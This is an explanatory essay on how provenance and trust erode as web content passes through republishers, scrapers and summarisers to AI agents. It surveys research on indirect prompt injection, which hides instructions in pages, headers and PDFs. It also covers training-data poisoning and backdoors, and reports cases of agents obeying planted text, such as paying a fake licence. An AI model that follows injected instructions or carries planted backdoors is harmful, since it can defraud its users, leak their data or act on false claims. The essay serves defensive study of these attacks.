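# How trust should degrade as content passes through aggregation chains to an AI agent

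## What an aggregation chain is and what it means to trust its output

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that fetch web pages, run code, send email or place orders. The model writes a message to a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the model receives the response as more text to read. This cycle repeats until the model ends its turn. OpenAI (2025) describes this loop in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, and warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse.

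Much of the text that agents fetch reaches them through intermediaries. News sites republish press releases, aggregators collect and rank the articles, scraping services strip web pages down to plain text, and other language models summarise the result. An aggregation chain is the sequence of parties and programs that copy, select or rewrite content between its origin and the agent. A hop is one step in that chain, where a party or program receives the content, may change it, and passes it on. People build these chains because nobody can watch every original source, but each hop gives another party a chance to add to or change the content.

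Provenance is a record of where content came from and what happened to it on the way. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page of security guidance, uses IBM's definition of provenance as a historical record of origins, built up from metadata (such as author, date and format) as data moves through successive processes. A complete record would let a reader at the end of a chain trace the content back through every hop. Often the reader gets only a link to the previous website, which is a much poorer substitute.

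### A recall notice on its way to a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer finds a fault in one of its pressure valves and publishes a recall notice on its website. The notice lists the affected batches, 310 to 340, and asks buyers to stop using them and to order free replacements from the manufacturer. A trade news site copies the notice into an article. An aggregator puts the article in its feed, on a page where readers can post comments. A scraping service extracts the text of that page and sells it. A language model condenses the extracted text into one paragraph. Finally, a factory's AI purchasing agent reads the paragraph and acts on it, cancelling some orders and placing others.

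Four hops separate the manufacturer from the agent: the trade site, the aggregator, the scraper and the summarising model. Anyone can comment on the aggregator's page, so a stranger with no connection to the manufacturer or the factory can add text to the chain without breaking into anything.

A person looking at the aggregator's page could easily tell the article from the comment, which sits below it in smaller type and under a username. But the scraper may discard that layout, and the summarising model may then merge the article and comment into one paragraph in a uniform style. The agent at the end would read a few sentences about valves, with nothing to show that one of them came from the stranger.

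The stranger could use this position to instruct any purchasing software that reads the page to send the replacement order to a different supplier. Or the stranger could add a false statement, for instance that the recall also covers batches 341 to 400. Because the false statement contains no command, an agent that ignored every instruction it found on the web would still cancel the wrong orders.

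### Why the agent receives one stream of text

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In OpenAI's format, the sequence represents a conversation, and each message in it has a role: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for the company that built the application, user for the person using it, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for what a program returned. The application sets the roles, and the model cannot alter them. The roles give the model some information about where its input came from.

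But the role only identifies the party that handed the text over last. In the recall case, the whole summary arrives as a tool message, so the manufacturer's words and the stranger's words carry the same label. The label also doesn't reliably stop the model from following instructions in the text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that everything eventually gets "glued together" into one token sequence, and that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by its origin. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but whether they follow a given instruction is a matter of probability. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore outside commands therefore makes it less likely to obey them but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

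OpenAI partly concedes this point, warning that if a developer pastes outside text into a prompt without any formatting, the model may find it extremely difficult to tell malicious instructions in that text from the developer's own. The company advises developers to put such material in a dedicated block for untrusted text or, failing that, in a structured format such as JSON or XML, which marks where the material begins and ends. This helps the model separate the developer's instructions from outside text, but it can't separate the manufacturer's words from the stranger's, because the scraper and the summarising model erased that boundary before the text reached the developer's software.

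Indirect prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, intending the agent to obey them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never exchanges a message with the agent. The success rate varies with the model and its defences, and the damage depends on what else the agent can reach. An agent can leak private data to an attacker if it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The factory's purchasing agent has all three, since it holds account details and negotiated prices, reads text from the open web and writes to suppliers.

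### Authority, integrity and credibility

"Should the agent trust this summary?" sounds like one question, but it can mean several, and the answers come apart.

Authority is whether a text should direct what the agent does. Integrity is whether the text is free from influence by anyone not trusted to write it. Credibility is how likely the text's claims are to be true. The recall case includes examples of most combinations of the three.

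| What reaches the agent | Authority | Integrity | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request from the factory's purchasing manager, who has mistyped the batch numbers | Yes | Intact | Low |
| The manufacturer's notice, read directly from its website | None | Intact, unless someone has broken into the site | High |
| The same notice, from a manufacturer that has quietly left out a faulty batch | None | Intact | Low on that point |
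| A stranger's comment that the manufacturer has since widened the recall, which a second notice confirms | None | Lost | High |
| A stranger's comment telling purchasing software to use another supplier | None | Lost | Does not apply: a command is neither true nor false |

Technical safeguards do least against the dishonest manufacturer. RAND's list of checks for digital documents includes hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes, and digital signatures, which tie a file to the holder of a secret key. Both bear on integrity. A valid signature on the recall notice would show that nobody had changed the text since the manufacturer signed it, but the list of batches would still be incomplete. RAND also lists signals for scoring how trustworthy a source is, such as citation counts and institutional affiliation. Those bear on credibility, and they would not reveal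 that a stranger had added a sentence to an otherwise reputable page. Anyone who combines all these signals into one trust score can no longer tell whether a low score indicates a problem with integrity or with credibility, and nothing in either list bears on authority.

Part of the confusion comes from how research has divided the subject. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on recording what agents do and why. They observe that people who study whether claims have sources call a retrieved passage evidence, people who build retrieval systems call the same passage context, and security researchers, who track how untrusted data spreads through a program, call it a taint source. Their framework distinguishes influence from support. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an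 action without supporting anything.

In the factory example, a log can show that the summary triggered the replacement order without showing whether the recall warranted it. Likewise, if the agent orders the right valves, the correct outcome does not show whether it relied on the manufacturer's list or on a stranger's lucky guess. An investigator has to know which parties could influence the text to judge its integrity, and needs separate evidence for the claim to judge its credibility.

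### Why authority does not fade with distance

The rules that developers have published do not make a text's authority over an agent decline gradually as the text passes along the chain. They do not, for example, give the manufacturer's notice some power to direct the agent at the source, less after the trade site has copied it, and hardly any after a model has summarised it.

OpenAI ranks instructions in six levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in other messages. The model should treat any instructions it finds there as information. Even the manufacturer's own web page, fetched directly, is a tool output. Third-party content therefore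 has no authority at the first hop, so later hops cannot reduce its authority. When the manufacturer uses the notice to ask buyers to order replacements, the agent learns that the manufacturer wants them to, but whether it places an order depends on what the factory has asked it to do.

The steps in an aggregation chain cannot add authority to the content they pass on. The summarising model may shorten "the manufacturer asks buyers to order replacements" to "order replacements", which looks like a command but has the same authority as the original sentence. This holds even if the summariser and the purchasing agent are copies of the same model, because an assistant's output carries no authority of its own.

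People sometimes delegate their authority to text the model reads. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the directions in the project's README file, and OpenAI accepts this as implicit delegation. To decide how far the delegation goes, the model should consider which tool call produced the text, how trustworthy the source is, and how much control the user probably has over it. An instruction file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. The model should ignore directions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask first if a direction might be intended but could do serious harm.

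The authority is better understood as the user's throughout, even though it seems to vary by degree, which would be a reason to let it decay. The clues help the model estimate whether the user meant to lend that authority to this text, and whether the text is still the one the user had in mind. The second question is about integrity. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page, which now calls for switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The user did delegate to the page, but not to the altered text, so the assistant should stop and ask.

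The factory could meet the same problem. Suppose the purchasing manager tells the agent to carry out the steps in the manufacturer's recall notice. That instruction gives authority to the notice, but not to anything a stranger posted under a copy of it. An agent that has only the summary cannot tell which steps were in the notice, so it cannot safely assume that the manager authorized everything in the summary. Distance does matter here, because each hop makes it less certain that the text is the manufacturer's.

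Delegation can also be narrow. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop lets customers' stated preferences govern only the style of its assistant's replies. If a customer adds a demand for free shipping to those preferences, the assistant follows the style preferences but doesn't grant the free shipping. The factory could likewise rely on the notice to decide which batches to send back, but choose the supplier itself.

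These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI published a new one on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the update by saying that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so the ranking described here very probably still stands. The new edition makes manipulation by third parties a separate risk category. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A false note in an agent's memory could therefore change the agent's idea of what the factory intends,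 even though the note has no authority to command anything.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on ranked rules. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) consists mostly of factors and priorities for the model to weigh, but it does settle whom the model works for. In presenting the document, Anthropic names Claude's "principals" as Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. It adds that supplementary guidelines might cover specific matters such as tool integrations. Websites, aggregators and scraping services are not on the list, so Claude has no duty to obey a recall notice on the notice's own authority, however few hops it has travelled.

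Authority depends on who issued an instruction, so ordinary software can enforce it without judging the content. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, a guide for developers by alokrm, uses the example of an assistant that summarises support tickets. A ticket that asks for an email to be sent does not give the assistant permission to send one. The application should fix the permitted purpose, resources and outputs before the model reads anything, then check each proposed action against that record, on the assumption that the model may well be fooled by the ticket. A factory that allowed orders only to approved suppliers would block the stranger's attempt to redirect the purchase, even if the agent were completely deceived. The same check would not stop the false batch numbers, because the factory permits its agent to cancel orders for recalled valves, and no permission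 check can establish which valves the manufacturer recalled.

That leaves integrity and credibility, which don't always change in the same direction. Each hop adds people or programs that could have altered the text, so integrity can only fall unless somebody checks the content against the original. Credibility, however, can rise. If an editor at the trade site notices a misprinted batch number, phones the manufacturer and corrects it, the article is more likely to be true than the notice was, even though one more party has changed the wording. A single trust value that shrank by a fixed amount at every hop would get this case wrong, and it would be meaningless for authority, which was zero from the start. The remaining question is what an agent should lower at each hop, by how much, and on what evidence.

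## How injected instructions enter upstream of the agent

Text may pass through a website, a feed, a server, an extraction program, a search index and a fetching tool before it reaches an agent, and different people can write at each of these hops. How much a hop can damage the text's integrity depends on who can write there.

### The original page and its copies

A site's operator controls every part of a page, including parts that browsers never display, such as comments in the source code, metadata and structured data meant for search engines. Anyone who breaks into the site gets the same control.

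However, site operators wrote most known injections themselves. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of one monthly snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections, 80.6% of them written by site operators. Many operators want to keep AI scrapers away from their content or spoil whatever the scrapers collect. A valid signature does not protect against these injections, because the signer wrote them.

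On large sites, outsiders write much of the content. Hosted material such as job advertisements and marketplace listings contained 17.6% of the injections, on only 25 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Comments, forum posts and similar content contained 1.8%, spread over 81 hosts. The next party in the chain receives all of this from the site's own address, so a stranger's comment carries the site's reputation. Willison's weblog carries a warning that if a user is logged in to a bank or email account, merely having a browser's built-in AI assistant summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

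A feed is a machine-readable list of a site's new items that other sites and programs check for updates. Whoever controls or compromises a feed can put instructions in an item's title, description or body. *Prompt injection via RSS* (2026) describes this risk for security teams, who increasingly use AI tools to read and prioritise advisories from feeds. A republisher that builds its articles from a feed passes on the text of its items, and the republisher's own editors, advertisers and commenters could also have written some of what appears on the page.

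Link previews are a smaller example of the same problem. Social and messaging platforms build them by copying a page's metadata, where Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions. They call this a second-order route because an instruction in the metadata could spread through other programs that scrape and reuse the page.

### Response headers

A server sends headers with each page. These are short labelled lines, such as the date or file type, that the browser uses but does not show. The server's operator sets them, and a company that delivers the pages for the operator can set them too.

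*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan of 217 million responses for the security company Signals Corps. The scan found 7,959 sites sending headers meant for AI systems. Of these, 30 sent injection attempts and 7,271 only pointed to another resource, usually an llms.txt file, a site guide written for language models. An agent that follows the pointer opens a second document that its user never asked for.

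Republishing a page doesn't normally copy its headers. A trade site that copies the recall notice sends its own headers with the article, so an instruction in the manufacturer's headers would reach only programs that contact the manufacturer's server directly or use an archive that stores headers with the page.

### How extraction turns hidden text into ordinary text

An HTML file holds a page's words in nested elements. Style rules tell the browser what colour and size to make each element, where to put it, and whether to show it at all. A typical text extractor keeps the words and ignores the styles, so a paragraph that is hidden, or printed in white on a white background, comes out looking the same as the paragraphs around it.

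Saxton (2026) tested this in *Hidden prompts in web content* with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants. Five were invisible to a human reader: one in a source-code comment, one in an image description, one in a block hidden by the page's styles, one in white text and one in a single-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note. The extractor dropped the comment and the image description, so they never reached the model. The other four, three of them invisible on the page, arrived as plain text, no different from the collection days. A human reader would see that a subscription cost £52, while the model also received a request to tell the user it was free.

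The model followed none of the four instructions. Saxton asked about the bins by three routes, one of them an agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time the model answered correctly and listed the instructions as untrusted text. Saxton does not rely on this result, because the next page will use different wording.

A larger experiment suggests that extracting plain text from a web page makes models more likely to follow injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from live websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on extracted plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a snapshot of the rendered page's structure, and 0.2% on the raw response with its headers. This is probably because extraction removes the HTML styles and markup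 that mark a passage as hidden, leaving nothing to distinguish it from the article.

Of the runs on HTML pages and raw responses, 20.3% and 25.8% respectively ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long for the model. These errors make the fuller formats look safer than they are. On the other hand, plain-text extraction probably removed some injections, as it did in Saxton's test, so the models may have obeyed more than 3.9% of those they actually saw.

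An extractor could leave out elements that the page's styles switch off, but this would catch only a small share of hidden injections. Khodayari and colleagues found 281 injections hidden this way, compared with 2,397 hidden by matching the text colour to the background and 1,860 hidden by placing another element on top. To detect the last two kinds, a program has to work out what the finished page looks like.

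Injected instructions can still reach the model when it is given a picture of the page. Willison describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave, in which a screenshot contained instructions too faint for a person to notice. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser read and followed them.

PDF files have the same weakness, because the text that software extracts need not match what appears on the page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and asked for worked answers. The file's text layer also held a sixth question and several odder requests, including one for the model's identity. Both assistants ignored the odd requests but solved the sixth question, even though they noticed it was missing from the printed page. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant,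 so the result gives no failure rate. But it suggests that a model may be less inclined to refuse an injection that looks like more of the work the user requested. In the recall case, such an injection could be an extra batch number in the list.

### Search results and fetching tools

A search index stores text from many pages and ranks the pages against a query. Site owners can influence both the text and the ranking, and the agent at first sees only a short list of titles, extracts and addresses. An attacker can therefore get instructions to the agent through a page that ranks highly, without tampering with any page the agent already uses.

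Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's report from July 2026, describes two live campaigns that planted text for AI agents in web pages. In the first, a website posed as documentation for a software library and used keywords that developers would search for when an installation failed. Its hidden text and structured data presented a three-dollar licence as the routine fix for an error. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text contained instructions for language models to treat the imitation as the official site.

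Zscaler then built a test agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid for the fake licence. For the second campaign, the researchers removed the payment tools and asked the models which addresses to trust. No model accepted the imitation when it also had the real DeBank site for comparison. Without the real site, one model accepted the imitation when it appeared alongside other web sources, and another accepted it when it appeared alone.

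The fetching tool is the last entry point, and its developer decides how much of this reaches the model. If an outside company runs the tool, its staff could also change the text, by accident or on purpose. Firecrawl, a scraping company, warns that converting a page to Markdown can make malicious text visible but doesn't remove it.

Users may not know what their tools pass to the model. Andrews planted instructions in a site's headers and tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models received the headers during ordinary chores, such as checking that a site was up. By default, they did not act on the planted instructions, but they followed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user's prompt said to follow the site's directions. The user had delegated authority to the site, and the models extended it to text the user would never see.

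A site's operator can also detect the fetching tool and send it a different page from the one people get. Someone who investigates an incident by opening the page in a browser might then find nothing wrong with it. Andrews found 139 sites that recorded in a header whether they took the visitor for an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Those sites already try to distinguish bots from people, though the header alone doesn't prove that they serve bots different content.

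### How common injections are on the live web

Several groups have searched the public web for injections, using quite different methods. Google ran the same search on several monthly Common Crawl snapshots and published its results in April 2026. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's own monitoring data. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers only llms.txt files, which are guides for language models.

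| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, October 2025 | Search for 3,963 known phrases, then manual review of matches outside headers | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 snapshot | Search for AI-related keywords, setting aside headers not meant for AI systems | 30 sites with injection attempts |
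| Google | Snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each | Phrase search, then classification by Gemini, then human review | No total; malicious cases rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files, July 2026 | Analysis of the files' contents | "A few" injections |
| Unit 42 | Company monitoring data, size not given | Detection in that data | 12 cases described in detail |

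By the first of these counts, about eight pages in a million and about one host in 87,000 contain an injection. Both figures are minimums. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and an operator who shows the injection only to certain agents will not show it to an archive.

Khodayari and colleagues also give a higher total of 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts, but this total is a poor guide to how common injections are, because the team found most of the additional hosts by searching for injection phrases on Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected machines. Half of the 2,042 hosts carry versions of one sentence, so a single operator or a shared piece of software may have put it there.

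Few of the injections look like serious attacks. Andrews judged 22 of the 30 header cases to be pranks, and Google found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners. In the larger set from Khodayari and colleagues, 8,469 injections were meant to make the model produce garbage and 13 were meant to extract private data. Google's 32% rise is harder to interpret because the company did not publish the starting number.

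The security companies report more fraud, but they look for malicious sites, so we can't tell from their cases what is typical. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint researchers found hidden instructions for a complete PayPal transaction, as well as a widely distributed test text that may be used to identify vulnerable AI systems. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the same site selling running shoes, so their reports partly describe the same operation.

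### Attempts and confirmed successes

All of these counts are of attempts. Researchers measure how often attempts succeed with the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected action. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent, which Andrews cites, the rate was 23.6% without the company's mitigations and 11.2% with them. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real websites succeeded much less often, in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). That figure covers only summaries and doesn't show whether an agent with tools would have gone on to act.

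There is little evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an injection fooled an ad-checking system in use. Zscaler's four payments took place in a sandbox with no real money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small sum the website requested, as SC Media also reports. Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler's report does not show. The summary presented attempts as actual losses, a small example of how a false claim can arise in an aggregation chain without an attacker putting it there.

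At least one injection on a live site worked, though it was harmless. Firecrawl describes a man who hid an instruction in his LinkedIn profile that changed how recruiters' messages addressed him. Of the cases in these reports, this one comes closest to an instruction reaching its target through a copy. Recruiting software may work from scraped profiles, but we can't tell from the messages alone whether it read the live page or a copy.

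None of the surveys or incident reports documents an agent obeying an injection that reached it through a syndicated or scraped copy. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the surveys examined pages and did not follow the text to its readers. Republishers have had time to copy the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that 65.8% of year-old archived versions of the affected pages already contained an injection.

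## How aggregators spread poisoned data and false claims

If a developer's crawler collects a false claim, such as the stranger's extra batch numbers, a model can learn it in training and repeat it long afterwards. A search tool may also find the claim moments before the model answers. In both cases, the liar usually depends on an aggregator, such as a public dataset, web archive, search index or encyclopedia, to carry the claim to readers who would never have visited the original page.

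### Listed pages that change before download

Many public datasets for training image models are lists of web addresses with captions rather than the images, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. People who train on such a dataset must download the images, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between when a dataset's maintainer lists an image's address and when someone downloads the image. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can put any image at the listed addresses on that domain. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address. They estimated that it would cost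 $60 a year to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million listed images.

An attacker may need to poison far fewer images. In a trial on their own copy of the dataset, the researchers replaced 1,000 images for each target and trained a model on the result, which misclassified 60% of the target pictures. They chose images with suitable captions, on domains that cost up to $1,000 in total, so $60 might not buy the same result. They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned, but they found no evidence that anyone had tried.

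The attacker benefits from the maintainers' endorsement of the list. Someone downloading an image relies on the maintainers' earlier judgment of its address, and the list doesn't show that the domain now has a new owner.

The proposed fix is to publish a hash of each image with its address, so that the downloader can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now do this, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. One reason is that the check also discards many usable images. Of 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, but a resized image fails the check just as a poisoned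 one does.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia has a different weakness, the predictable timing of its snapshots. It asks developers not to crawl the live site and offers these periodic copies of all its articles instead. At the time of the study, the English edition made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. An attacker could therefore make a false edit shortly beforehand, a method the researchers call frontrunning.

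Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about a third of the corrections in the study took more than an hour. The researchers estimated from these timings that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, and into 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages. The estimates don't factor in account bans or limits on rapid editing, so nobody is likely to achieve these rates across the whole encyclopedia. An attacker who cares about only a few articles and can keep trying is a greater danger.

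Here the aggregator preserves an error that its source has already corrected. Visitors to the live article see the corrected text and can look up who made the false edit and when, but a developer who trains on the snapshot gets the false text under Wikipedia's name, with no sign that an editor removed it minutes later.

Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, which would make it harder to predict when each one is copied, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The researchers estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

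Neither fix works for the web as a whole, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept a claim only if many sites carry it. An attacker would then need many sites, which is an obstacle only if sites are expensive to run.

### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether backdoors are harder to plant in larger datasets, where each poisoned document makes up a smaller share of the text. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the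 adjustable numbers inside a model), and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. An aggregator therefore doesn't dilute this kind of attack by collecting more of the web, and doing so gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

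However, producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data, rather than the number needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

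In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 archived web pages. In their copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used to build a public training dataset. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would succeed.

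An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would need to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,500 would have comments. Automated commenting software could cover that many. The estimate depends on one set of filters and on simulated comments, and real sites may block the software. Still, it shows how the stranger's comment under the recall article could end up in a training set as part of the article.

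For some datasets, a language model rewrites web text into cleaner prose, which adds another hop. Graf and colleagues found that the rewriting removed most gibberish and repeated commands but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A well-written false claim reads like the content the rewriting is meant to preserve.

### Whether the effect survives further training

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary training as an assistant, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. This clean training removed most of the bias, and a larger share of it in larger models.

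Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported a less reassuring result in an October follow-up on backdoors, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, which associated a trigger with a command to download and run an attacker's program. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was a common kind of file path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. These figures are higher than the success rate per attempt would be, because one success in 32 attempts was enough.

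The attack worked best when documents stated the association as a fact in ordinary technical prose. Examples of an assistant carrying out the command were far less effective, reaching only 3.2% in the largest agent. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer who ran those tests would have found nothing wrong.

But this attack needed much more text than the gibberish backdoor. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. A rarer trigger had a 20.0% success rate with that amount, but only 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 documents. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour in a raw model, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the number needed to hijack an agent.

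Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the poison, while Graf and colleagues found that they kept less. The results may differ because the models learned different things. Clean conversations rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the response. A preference between two companies affects many ordinary answers, so training on them can correct it. Neither team trained a model close to the size of commercial ones.

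A model can also learn false facts without any trigger. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026) found that misinformation collected from Facebook affected a model's answers on the whole topic. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that a model with 8 billion parameters, after training on 40 false facts, believed 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. A network of sites that republishes one claim thousands of times may therefore gain little from most of the repetition, at least through training.

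### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots this way involves the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat, a group of websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. The network has about 150 sites in dozens of languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Because few people visit the sites, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the intended readers were chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

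In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of answers and debunked them in about 48%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The remaining answers were inconclusive.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test and got a much lower figure.

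| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, queried from Manchester and Bern |
| Prompts | Based on 15 false stories; full set not published | 13, all published: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
| Answers repeating false claims | About 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers citing Pravda sites | Not comparable | 8% (34 of 416) |

The two studies measured different things. The Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* objects that NewsGuard wrote two-thirds of its prompts to provoke falsehoods or present them as facts, and that it counted answers urging caution as disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues make a similar complaint about the counting. NewsGuard's figure is therefore closer to a stress test than to an estimate of what ordinary users see. The later study's 5% isn't an estimate of that either,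 because all its questions were also about known false claims. It averages results from 13 prompts, three of them on claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The later study also left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, and one of the four it tested, Gemini, repeated false claims in 13.5% of answers.

Alyukov and colleagues' main argument is that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered, so a search returns whatever else exists. All 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's prompts or to the obscure claims. None came in response to the three widely debunked claims, although the chatbots answered those 96 times. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

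This is good evidence about live search but weaker evidence about training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably retrieved it through search. If a chatbot had learned a false claim in training, it could repeat the claim without a link, and counting links would miss it. The low rate of repeated claims is better evidence against widespread grooming, though it comes from one day of testing in English.

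Data voids don't rule out manipulation either. A publisher can look for topics that nobody else covers, or invent a story so specific that no reliable outlet has mentioned it. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until it fills such a gap, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people sometimes create voids deliberately. Most plausibly, the network has little effect on well-covered topics and some effect on obscure ones. Few journalists write about valve recalls, so the factory's purchasing agent could still be affected.

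Aggregation helps the Pravda network by hiding where its claims come from. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the network's outlets as "seemingly independent websites", although repeating a claim across many sites does not independently confirm it. Wikipedia has also made the network's material look more respectable. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda pages as sources, which could let material from sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik back in under another name. Chatbots that used the network's articles did not disclose its links to Russia, even when their sources included reports of those links.

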